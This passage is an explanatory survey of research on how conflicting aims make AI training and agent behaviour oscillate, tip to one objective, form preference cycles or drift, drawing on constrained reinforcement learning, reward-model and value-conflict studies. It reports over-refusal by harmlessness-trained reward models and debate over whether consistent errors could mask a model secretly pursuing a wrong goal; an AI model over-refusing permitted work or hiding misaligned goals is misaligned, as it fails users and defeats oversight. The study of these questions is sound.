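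If the step size stays at 0.1, the cancellation eventually fails because the spiral grows faster than the averaging can shrink it. Using smaller steps in longer training is one way to guarantee a good average. With a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 updates, the point ends about 65 per cent further out than it began, but its average lies within 0.03 of the balance.

A developer normally releases the last iterate, the model as it stands when training stops, so a good average over training is of limited use. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) points out that averaging a neural network's parameters doesn't produce the average behaviour. A developer could instead keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each use, which researchers call a mixture policy. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026)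 objects that this takes a lot of memory and can be dangerous, because any single version may break the limit badly. Under a mixture policy, some of the coding agent's runs would be reckless and others timid, much like those of the all-or-none agent.

Averages also hide the problem from the people training the agent. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walking figure to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curve looked stable when averaged over several training runs. In a single run, the figure alternated as training went on between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

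### A quarter of a cycle late

This kind of lag was already familiar in engineering. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised the standard penalty update as integral control, in which a controller responds to the running total of past errors. They trained simulated robots to reach a goal while limiting contact with hazards, and in most of the environments the cost overshot its limit or oscillated. In one example the penalty lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees), which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. The table above shows the same lag, with the excess peaking at update 0 and the penalty at about update 16.

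To fix this, Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the penalty. The proportional term depends on the current excess, so it is zero when the agent meets the limit. In the six-round example, a proportional term of 0.2 per excess change would make the penalty 0.9, 1.2, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.6. The penalty would peak in the second and third rounds and would already be falling when the agent reached the limit. In practice the costs would change too, because the agent would respond to the new penalties. The derivative term depends on how fast the cost is rising, so it can raise the penalty before the agent breaks the limit. It acts only when the cost rises, so that it doesn't slow a fall in cost.

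Making the penalty update faster also removed the oscillations, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. With a proportional term, the penalty stayed fairly steady and the robots kept high rewards over a wide range of settings.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) that the three-term controller is highly sensitive to its settings, which rarely transfer well from one task to another. Their version estimates the disturbances that drive the cost away from its target and cancels them. It also tightens the limit gradually from the agent's initial cost, so that training doesn't begin with a sharp correction. In the best case, it reduced the rate of violations on a set of safety benchmarks by 74 per cent.

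### Getting the last model to settle

Another family of methods, called optimistic, predicts the next update from the last two. The ordinary rule uses the current gradient, which is the direction that most improves the score, while the optimistic rule uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the two-variable example, this replaces yₜ in the first line with 2yₜ − yₜ₋₁ and xₜ in the second with 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁. With a step size of 0.1, each update still turns the point by nearly 6 degrees, but now also moves it about 0.5 per cent closer to the balance. After a full circle, the point is about 27 per cent closer.

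Li and colleagues proved that the last iterate of a method of this kind converges to the best policy, with an error that shrinks by at least a constant factor per update. They assumed that some policy stays strictly within every limit, that rewards are bounded, and that the starting model gives every possible response some minimum probability. They also treated the policy as a freely adjustable table of probabilities. For a policy with parameters, such as a neural network, they proved only that the last iterate reaches a neighbourhood of the best policy, whose size depends on the errors in the updates. This weaker result requires further assumptions about smoothness and the accuracy of each update.

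The paper illustrates the result with a choice between two actions, which could stand for acting and asking. Acting earns a reward of 1 and asking earns 0. The limit lets the model act at most 30 per cent of the time, and the best policy acts exactly that often. With the same step sizes, ordinary training kept oscillating, while the optimistic version settled.

Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to be helpful within a limit on unsafe responses, using about 27,000 prompts. The optimistic version of the method met the safety limit and kept competitive helpfulness scores, while the ordinary version ended up less safe. They deliberately chose large step sizes to destabilise the ordinary version, so the result shows that the optimistic version can stabilise training, but not that ordinary safety training is usually unstable. The helpfulness and safety scores came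 from reward models rather than people.

The experiment also differed from the theorem, which uses predictions on both sides. In the experiment, only the penalty used them, while the policy followed a standard algorithm. Moskovitz and colleagues had proved that prediction on one side alone isn't always enough. In the two-variable example, a correction to the penalty equal to the step size roughly cancels the outward movement and leaves the point circling. A correction five times as large pulls the point inward by about 2 per cent per update.

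In *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain when the one-sided correction works. The correction makes the penalty rise more slowly when violations are shrinking. They proved that, for limits that must hold exactly, it produces the same sequence of models as the augmented Lagrangian method, a technique from the 1960s that adds a penalty on the square of the violation. For limits that allow slack, the two methods can settle at the same solutions. A strong enough correction removes the oscillations near a solution, but one that is too strong can slow training. The match between the two methods holds only when training makes exactly one policy update for each penalty update.

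Lu and colleagues use the augmented method explicitly. They proved that its last iterate comes within any chosen error ε of the best policy, for policies stored as tables and for a simple class of policies with parameters. The proof's bound on the number of gradient calculations grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64. The tabular proof also assumes that training can start in every possible situation. No coding agent meets that condition. In simulated control tasks with neural networks, however, the method performed about as well as established ones.

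### How a weighted sum tips

Training on a weighted sum of the two objectives, with fixed weights, avoids circling. Small, accurate updates can only raise this single score, so training should not return to behaviour it has left. It can still fail by pursuing one objective and neglecting the other.

Suppose an agent divides ten units of effort between aims A and B, so that A + B = 10. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the total reward is 0.51A + 0.49B. Moving one unit from B to A always gains 0.02, however little effort is left on B, so the best choice is A = 10 and B = 0. Swapping the weights makes the best choice A = 0 and B = 10. With equal weights, every split scores 5, so none is better than another.

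The result changes if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. With logarithmic rewards, the total is 0.51 ln A + 0.49 ln B. The best split makes the last unit of each aim worth the same, so 0.51/A = 0.49/B, which gives A = 5.1 and B = 4.9. Swapping the weights now moves only 0.2 units from A to B. A developer who wants a stable compromise therefore needs diminishing returns somewhere in the score, because tuning the weights alone cannot produce one.

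Finding the right penalty in constrained training and then freezing it fails for the same reason. Moskovitz and colleagues call this the scalarization fallacy. In the example of acting and asking, the right penalty is 1, which gives both actions the same total score, so a model with no other incentive would be indifferent between them. At a penalty of 0.99 it should always act, and at 1.01 it should always ask, but no fixed penalty would make it act 30 per cent of the time.

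Language-model training usually includes a further term, an anchor, that lowers the reward as the model moves away from the version it started from. Like diminishing returns, the anchor makes the best rate of acting change gradually with the penalty instead of jumping, though the change can still be steep. In Li and colleagues' example, the starting version acts 30 per cent of the time and the anchor's strength is 0.05. By their formula for the best policy, a penalty of 0.9 instead of 1 would raise the rate of acting to 76 per cent, and a penalty of 1.1 would lower it to 5 per cent. With an anchor ten times stronger, a penalty of 0.9 would raise the rate only to 34 per cent.

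Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, trained the language model Mistral-7B for helpfulness alone, for safety alone, and for both together. On one dataset, training for helpfulness alone raised the model's helpfulness score from 2.3 to 9.5 but cut its share of harmless responses from 69 to 39 per cent. Training for safety alone raised the harmless share to 99 per cent but lowered the helpfulness score to −7.2. Their method, which at each update balances the direction that improves helpfulness against the one that improves safety, reached a helpfulness score of 7.5 with 84 per cent harmless responses. The model could therefore reach a good compromise instead of ending at one extreme.

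### When one objective improves at another's expense

Tipping can also occur among aims that seem compatible. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained small language models to answer maths problems accurately, clearly and concisely. They compared ten ways of combining the three rewards, nine established and one new one of their own. In 19 of 30 training experiments, one objective fell clearly from its peak while another improved, which they counted as interference. The objective that fell was always accuracy.

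Training on several objectives caused most of the loss of accuracy. One model ended training with 53.5 per cent of its answers correct when it trained on accuracy alone, and 35.9 per cent when it trained on a plain weighted sum of all three objectives. Some of the decline from peak accuracy would have happened anyway, since accuracy fell by about 6 points when it was the only objective and by 14 when it was combined with the others.

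In Lu and Jiang's explanation, a small update improves accuracy on a prompt if, among the model's current responses to it, those with higher total scores tend to be more accurate. If they tend to be less accurate, the update reduces accuracy. In their simplest case, a model chooses between a good and a bad response, and the total score favours the bad one. Each update then adds a constant amount to the log odds of the bad response. If that amount is 0.1 and the bad response starts at a probability of 10 per cent, it reaches 50 per cent after 22 updates and 90 per cent after 44. The good response never recovers, because the total score continues to favour the bad one.

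This rule predicts only the effect of the next small update, and it missed some of the declines that Lu and Jiang observed. In the maths experiments, it almost never predicted that training on the total score would lower accuracy, yet accuracy still fell from its peak. The same was true when a model learned to summarise news articles. Its summaries shrank from 44 tokens (pieces of words) to about four and lost most of their content, while their score for faithfulness rose.

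Interference also depended heavily on the model. Two versions of Qwen2.5 accounted for 18 of the 19 cases. Under the same procedure, Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model of similar size, improved on all three objectives with eight of the ten methods. A result from one model is therefore a poor guide to whether the same two aims will conflict in another.

The conflict between two objectives can already exist in the reward model before the main training starts. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Of the test items that at least one of the single-objective models judged correctly, the model trained on both also judged 57 per cent correctly on helpfulness tasks and 62 per cent on harmlessness tasks.

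That is a demanding comparison, because two specialists with opposite habits will between them get nearly everything right. XSTest, which contains both requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer, shows the mixed models in a better light:

| Training | Correct when refusing is right (%) | Correct when answering is right (%) | Average of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7 | 5.8 | 52.2 |
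| Helpfulness only | 11.5 | 91.4 | 51.4 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 | 75.0 |

Each specialist nearly always favours the same response, either refusing or answering, whatever the request. The mixed models do worse than the better specialist in each column, but they distinguish the two kinds of request much better than the specialists do. They come closest to resolving the competing drives, in the sense used for agents.

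Tanwar and Atanasova found that about half of the neurons they linked to either aim were linked to both, compared with 30 per cent expected by chance. They copied the activity of these shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. On harmlessness tasks, activity from the two specialists tended to push the mixed model's judgments in opposite directions, but on helpfulness tasks it had almost no effect. This supports the idea that two aims can compete for the same parts of a network, at least in small reward models. But a reward model only scores text, so the finding doesn't show that an agent's behaviour alternates.

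### What circling in training would predict about a finished agent

Circling in training does not by itself make an agent swing within a run, because training changes a model's parameters and ordinary use does not. An agent has the same parameters at step 5 of a run as at step 15. The circle in the two-variable example connects different versions of a model, such as a bold one at update 0 and a timid one at update 32. A developer who released either version would get an agent that was fairly consistently bold or timid. For an agent to swing within a run, something has to change during the run, such as the text in its context, the random sampling of each choice, or the parameters themselves if the developer keeps training the model while it works.

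If training circles instead, caution should rise and fall across checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, with the penalty following about a quarter of a cycle behind. Whether the released model leans toward caution or action should then depend on when training stopped. Suppose that the probability of acting moves smoothly between 0.3 and 0.7 over a training cycle, and that researchers run checkpoints from the whole cycle on the same 20-step task. Within each run, the choices would look like tosses of a biased coin. Across all the runs, the variance of the run averages would be about 0.03, compared with 0.0125 for the coin-tossing agent. None of the training studies above made this comparison with a language-model agent.

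If training tips to one side, the agent should favour one objective from its first step and in most of its runs. Agents that start balanced and then come to pursue only one objective during a long task need another explanation, since their parameters stay fixed throughout.

Successful training could also produce an agent that switches. In the example of acting and asking, the best policy chooses at random, acting 30 per cent of the time. Over 20 steps, an agent with that policy would switch about eight times, and if the steps differed in risk, its record would count as oscillation without a rhythm. It would switch because the training had exactly met a limit on the average. Li and colleagues' example contains only one situation, so the agent can meet the limit only by choosing at random. An agent that can tell risky steps from safe ones could meet a similar limit largely by asking at the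 risky ones, so a developer who sees random switching should check whether the training rewarded the agent for making that distinction.

Training may also cause swinging less directly. If the penalty gives acting and asking equal total scores, training may leave a model nearly indifferent between them. Small influences, such as the wording of a request or the agent's own last action, could then decide which it does. Conflicting training signals might similarly leave two answers nearly tied, which could help explain reports of models that thrash between answers while reasoning. Researchers could test this conjecture by training copies of one model with different penalties and then changing only the previous action in the context. If near-indifference is the cause, the change should most affect the copies that act and ask about equally often. This should hold even when the effect is measured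 in log odds, which adjusts for the fact that probabilities near 50% move more easily.

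## Asking for the same choice many times: cycles, mixtures and reversals

Researchers don't need access to a finished model's training to study how it handles conflicting aims. They can ask it to choose between the same two options many times, each time in a new conversation. Its earlier answers aren't included, so it can't imitate them. The answers still vary because the software picks each word partly at random from those the model rates as likely.

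If an agent chose according to one fixed ranking of the options, its answers would be consistent with that ranking, apart from some noise. Sometimes the answers instead form a *preference cycle*, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### How three consistent orderings make a cycle

Suppose a coding agent finds an old directory and can ask the user about it, archive it or delete it. The agent ranks these options in one of three ways, each a third of the time. When it prioritizes caution, it prefers asking, then archiving, then deleting. When it prioritizes speed, it prefers archiving, then deleting, and puts asking last because a question stops the work. When it prioritizes tidiness, it prefers deleting, then asking, and puts archiving last because an archive keeps the clutter.

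| Options offered | Caution first | Speed first | Tidiness first | All answers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask or archive | Ask | Archive | Ask | Ask, 67% |
| Archive or delete | Archive | Archive | Delete | Archive, 67% |
| Delete or ask | Ask | Delete | Delete | Delete, 67% |

If an agent switches equally often between three rankings of the same options (A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B), it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. The pooled answers form a cycle, even though each answer came from a consistent ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox, with voters in place of the agent's three rankings.

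If an agent's choices come from a mixture of rankings that doesn't depend on which pair it is offered, the rates at which it chooses ask over archive, archive over delete and delete over ask can't all exceed two thirds. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of these choices, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200. If the agent made each choice 90 per cent of the time, the total would be 270, and the ranking it used would have to depend on the pair.

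Psychologists have faced this problem when studying people. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky offered people gambles in which a slightly higher chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. Some people chose the larger prize when the odds were similar but the better odds when they differed widely, so their choices formed cycles. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) reanalyzed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and showed that the data from many of these studies are consistent with people who have a ranking without cycles at every moment, though not always the same ranking.

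### Is it one ordering with noise?

The usual account of a model's preferences is simpler than a mixture. It gives every option a single score, or utility, and adds random noise to each score whenever the model chooses. In the Bradley–Terry model, the most common version, the probability of choosing A over B is

1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

where s_A and s_B are the scores. A lead of one point wins 73 per cent of the time. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a close relative of this model to the choices of language models and argued that larger models have more coherent preferences. On this account a cycle is an accident of sampling, and more samples should make it disappear.

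Single-score models of this kind, with independent noise, must satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. If an agent chooses A over B at least half of the time, and B over C at least half of the time, then it must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If the rates are 60 and 70 per cent, it must choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. In the directory example, the agent should choose asking over deleting at least 67 per cent of the time, but it does so only 33 per cent of the time, a shortfall of about 33 points.

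Chawla and colleagues looked for such shortfalls in seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In four tasks with 50 items each, the models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the US city with more people, the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on the ethics of self-driving cars. Each model saw all 1,225 possible pairs in each task, several times in each order and under each of four wordings of the instructions, with random letters as labels.

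To find out how large a shortfall chance could produce, they ranked the items by average win rate and fitted a curve that turns the gap between two items' averages into a probability of winning. The curve could take any shape as long as it never fell. They then used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers. The real shortfall was larger than the simulated average in nearly every combination of model and task. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

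Wording and order could create a false cycle, just as pooling three orderings does. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and the excess remained. The median excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With this many samples, an excess too small to matter can still be statistically significant.

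### How many orderings fit the answers

A single ordering therefore fails, at least with independent noise. Chawla and colleagues instead proposed a mixture of up to five orderings, or components, each with its own score for every item. Each answer begins with a random draw of one component, and πₖ is the probability of drawing component k. With probability αₖ, the language model then picks one of the two options at random, with equal chances, which allows for cases where it can't or won't decide. Otherwise it chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, using that component's scores.

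They summarise each result as an effective number of components, e raised to the power −Σ πₖ ln πₖ, where πₖ is the proportion of the time component k is used. Two components used equally often count as 2, but a 90 to 10 split counts as only 1.38 because one component is rarely used.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
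| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

The fitting procedure did not settle properly for the four figures with an asterisk.

On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B followed one ordering, which spared children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. The human answers in the Moral Machine data split into three components. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, resembled Gemma 4's ordering. Another, with 26 per cent, reversed it, sparing doctors, executives and people crossing legally. The remaining 15 per cent was unrelated to Gemma 4's ordering. The human mixture may simply reflect disagreement between the many people who answered, whereas a language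 model's mixture comes from one set of parameters.

Some components make less sense as moral outlooks. In one of its two orderings, Gemma 3 12B protects pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller. A mixture also need not involve competing aims, since several models had more than one component on questions of fact. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third among the 50 cities in two components, which together had 41 per cent of the weight, and 41st in its main one. That looks like confusion about Denver rather than a conflict between drives. An analyst who finds two components in an agent's choices between asking and acting would also have to rule out factual confusion, for instance by checking whether the agent misjudges how risky certain commands are.

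The estimates near five are the least reliable. Chawla and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with one, two, three and five known components. It recovered a single component's scores almost perfectly. With five, it found the dominant component but made larger errors on the rare ones. It also did worse when many components resembled each other, and when random choice produced most of the answers. Since the method allows at most five components, DeepSeek-R1 14B's score of 4.89 is best read as "several", and the true number could be higher.

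Prediction is the better test here, as it is for hidden states. Chawla and colleagues withheld a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. It gained little or nothing on jokes and city populations, even though the effective number of components reached 3.49 for jokes and 4.86 for city populations. A high number of components is therefore weak evidence that the extra orderings are real unless the mixture also predicts better.

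The two halves of the study also give conflicting results in places. OLMo 3 7B had one of the five largest excess shortfalls on half-lives, 7.7 points, but the mixture model found only one component. For Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, the excess was 3.3 points and the number of components was 1.00. If there is only one ordering in these cases, something else must produce the shortfall. It could be noise that affects related items together, which Chawla and colleagues say their model can't separate from a mixture. The test itself could also produce it, because a single-score model implies only approximately that winning depends on the gap between average win rates.

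### Cycles that no mixture explains

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, designed a reward model that includes cycles as part of human preferences. It starts from the log odds that one response beats another. Under their assumptions, these log odds split in exactly one way into a ranking part, which is the difference between the two responses' scores, and a cyclic part, in which each response's wins and losses balance out over all its rivals.

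Rock, paper, scissors has only the cyclic part. The model represents the cyclic part by placing each response on a circle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, so that the result depends on the angle between two responses. If asking, archiving and deleting sit a third of a turn apart and the cyclic part has a strength of 1, the log odds are sin 120° = 0.87, and each option beats the next 70 per cent of the time. At a strength of 2.5, this rises to 90 per cent. The ranking part can place a fourth option above all three, which a purely cyclic model of fixed size can't always do.

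Even the weaker of these cycles exceeds the limit of two thirds, so data could in principle distinguish a real cycle from a mixture of rankings. The directory example could not, because its rates are exactly at the limit and both models fit it perfectly. In the prediction test, Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture with single orderings, not with a cyclic model, so the result favours several orderings over one but leaves open whether some of the cycles are real. The evidence for the cyclic part is modest so far. On a standard test of reward models, Huang and colleagues report a gain of 1.23 per cent with a small model, Gemma-2B. That test concerns preferences between written answers rather than an agent's conflicting aims.

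Forcing a choice may cause part of the inconsistency. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had language models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. The judges changed their verdict about 35 per cent of the time when they compared the two answers directly, but 9 per cent when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. In another test, where both answers followed every instruction equally well, the judges called a tie in 2 to 7 per cent of direct comparisons but gave identical scores in 85 to 93 per cent of cases when they scored the answers separately.

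A seven-point scale makes ties easy, so some of this contrast comes from the scale. But a comparison can evidently turn a trivial difference into a preference. If training has left an agent nearly indifferent between asking and acting, a possibility raised in the previous section, forced choices would make its preferences look stronger and less stable than they are. Researchers could check for this by having the agent rate how appropriate each action is, one at a time.

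### Changing the role, the instruction and the framing

Chawla and colleagues varied the wording of their questions to cancel its effects. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, changed the context to find out which values give way. They took ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, tradition, achievement and self-direction (independent thought and action), and picked 12 pairs that tend to conflict. Each pair appeared in three scenarios, set in public, professional and personal life. With several versions of each scenario, they put 1,440 questions to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Another model, GPT-4o, scored how strongly each answer expressed a value on a scale from 1 to 6. Its scores agreed with those of three human raters about as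 well as the raters agreed with each other.

Assigning a role had a large, consistent effect. In a dispute over mass surveillance, for example, a model might have to argue as a security official or as a civil-rights activist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model expressed the value most strongly when its role favoured that value, less when it had no role, and least when its role opposed it. The gap between the favouring and opposing roles averaged 2.46 points. An explicit instruction to live by one supreme principle had an even stronger effect. In the two models that received it, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, the chosen value ranked first every time, even when it had started last, as hedonism had for GPT-5.2.

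Asking for praise or criticism of a value produced less uniform results. When the prompt invited criticism, all ten models gave negative verdicts on stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition. None gave a negative verdict on self-direction or universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and the models split evenly on security and benevolence. When the prompt invited praise, the average verdict on power and conformity was still slightly negative.

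Zhang and colleagues also pressured the models with a prompt that demanded an immediate choice, forbade compromise and warned that delay would cause systemic failure. All ten models gave security higher priority and hedonism lower priority. Seven also lowered the priority of self-direction, which all ten had defended against criticism. A model can therefore defend a value against one kind of challenge but lower its priority under another, so a single test of how firmly a model holds a value is likely to mislead.

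### When a reversal is reasonable

Most of these changes are context-dependent reversals as defined here, but few of them are evidence of a fault in the models. If someone asks for the security official's case, a model that argues for privacy instead is doing the job badly. The same is true of a model that defends ambition when asked to criticise it. The result shows that the models follow instructions, but it gives little evidence of which value they would favour if left to choose.

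The effect of pressure is harder to judge. A warning of systemic failure, if true, is a good reason to care more about security. But the prompt also imposed a deadline and ruled out compromise, which have no obvious bearing on whether security matters more than pleasure. Three versions of the prompt, from mild to severe, had similar effects on Qwen3-Max, so a quirk of wording is an unlikely explanation, but the results don't show which part of the prompt was responsible. A cleaner experiment would vary the warning, the deadline and the ban on compromise one at a time.

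Zhang and colleagues found another shift when the models went from a questionnaire about general values to concrete conflicts. Benevolence and tradition rose in all ten models, while conformity fell in nine and universalism in eight. The researchers describe this as a move from ideals to pragmatism. The shift need not be inconsistent, because the questionnaire and the conflicts test different things. A person can sincerely believe that everyone deserves equal treatment and still put a sick relative first in a particular dispute.

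For a coding agent, the earlier examples of the throwaway copy and the renamed tool are clear cases of a relevant and an irrelevant change of context. For less clear cases, researchers could ask people to rate each change as relevant or irrelevant before the agent runs, as they would for the risk of each step, and then count only the reversals that follow irrelevant changes.

### How much of the error is inconsistency?

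Models also vary when the question stays the same. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, a separate team, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict which emoji belongs to a message. They repeated each question five times with the randomness set low, and more than half of the questions got inconsistent answers. The models still tended to repeat one answer, which was often wrong. The share of repeats that gave the most common answer exceeded the share that gave the right one by 39 percentage points for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek-V3. The team found a similar mixture of inconsistency and repetition in 106 models' answers to questions about values. However, it compared the models with groups of people by the average and spread of their answers, which can't distinguish one loose cluster from two tight clusters that disagree.

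Hägele and colleagues turned the contrast between stubborn and scattered mistakes into a measure. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if the mistakes are scattered around a correct average.

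They used three versions of the formula, with similar results. The version based on squared error is the easiest to work through. For a multiple-choice question with four options, it gives:

| Answers to one question | Error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Each option equally often | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise one particular wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

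A model that is nearly always right scores as more incoherent than one that guesses, because the measure depends on the kind of errors a model makes and not on how many it makes. If a question has only two options, such as asking or acting, the measure for that question equals the share of right answers. It adds information beyond that share only when it is calculated over many questions. A model that is always right on half of them and always wrong on the rest scores 0, while one that guesses at random on every question scores 0.5.

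The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questionnaires on AI risk. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all more than a year old. On every task, errors were more incoherent where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions call for more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split the 30 or more answers to each question at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although it was about as accurate as the shorter half.

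Model size had no such consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, with a lot of noise. In an artificial task, small networks learned to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

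Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number, as theory predicts. This helps little when an agent has to act, because actions such as deleting a directory can't be averaged.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

The paper drew criticism as soon as it appeared. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments, while the abstract stressed the exceptions. He also objected to the word "incoherence", because a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever errs. A high incoherence score would therefore be no assurance that such a model lacked harmful goals.

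Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the effect of size depends on how one weighs the experiments, but that the effect of length is "extremely robust". He defended the measure as a description of how models fail when they do. On this view, the errors of a model that secretly and consistently pursued the wrong goal would count as bias. He also apologised for sloppy writing in the accompanying blog post. Hägele and colleagues revised the post to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", which left the two sides fairly close on the effect of size.

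*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding about length on the grounds that a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the answers to a question, whereas a long one could support any of them. Long answers would then vary more because of the question, whichever model produced them. Hägele and colleagues' own results also suggest caution, because error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when they raised the amount of reasoning allowed. If length itself caused error-incoherence, it should have risen. Models may instead reason at length because an attempt is already going badly.

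In the discussion below RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name and said the team had not studied whether errors within a single transcript are correlated. In the software repairs, for example, the score depended on which tests the finished code passed, so an agent that changed its approach ten times would score the same as one that never changed it if their code passed the same tests.

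### What separate conversations leave out

None of the repeated-choice experiments can distinguish an agent that draws an ordering at the start of a run and keeps it from one that draws a new ordering at every step. When each question has its own conversation, both agents give the same distribution of answers. Over a run of 20 steps, the first would behave like the all-or-none agent and the second like the coin-tossing agent. Chawla and colleagues' model assumes a new draw for every comparison, but that assumption can't be tested with their data because no two comparisons shared a conversation.

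Asking about all three pairs in one conversation would help distinguish the two. In the directory example, an agent that kept its ordering would never contradict itself within a conversation. An agent that drew a new ordering for each pair would choose ask over archive, archive over delete and delete over ask in 8 out of 27 conversations, and the reverse cycle in 1 out of 27, so a third of its conversations would contain a cycle. But the agent would see its earlier answers, and it might keep to an ordering only to stay consistent with them.

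## Long tasks that set two aims against each other

In a long task, the agent sees its earlier decisions and their results, so it can form a habit, drift or correct itself in ways it can't across separate conversations. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 gave agents 5 to 100 connected decisions with conflicting aims. Most changes within runs looked like drift. When agents fell into a rhythm, they mostly cycled between different amounts of the same thing, not between opposing aims.

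### Keeping levels steady for 100 steps

Pihlakas and Kuriakose built the simplest of these tasks. The agent manages a few numbers in a text-only simulation and answers each prompt with one or two whole numbers. Every prompt contains the rules, the current state, the latest rewards and the full history of the run. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each played four simulations ten times, for 100 steps per run.

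| Simulation | What the agent decides | What good play requires | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | How many potatoes to harvest | A steady harvest that lets the stock regrow | Claude 3.5 Haiku took too many; GPT-4o mini took too few, often in a repeating pattern |
| One target | How much to eat | Keeping one bodily level near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | How much of each of two foods to eat | Keeping two independent levels near their targets | Both models pushed one level far above its target |
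| Two stockpiles | How to divide up to ten units per step | Building up both, because each extra unit is worth less than the last | Both models tended to put everything into one |

In the simulation with one target, the level changes at each step by a random amount between −5 and +3, so it tends to fall. The agent can raise the level by eating but can't lower it, so it has to wait when the level is too high. It earns one point for each unit it eats. Once the level is more than ten units from the target, the agent loses ten points for each unit of distance, so it loses 110 points when the level is 11 above the target. The penalty depends only on the present level, so this isn't hysteresis as defined here, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose call the tolerated range a hysteresis band.

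Both models succeeded with one target, so they could follow the rules, including doing nothing when the level was too high. They had trouble applying the same rules to two levels at once, even though neither level affected the other.

### A harvesting cycle that continued after the stock was full

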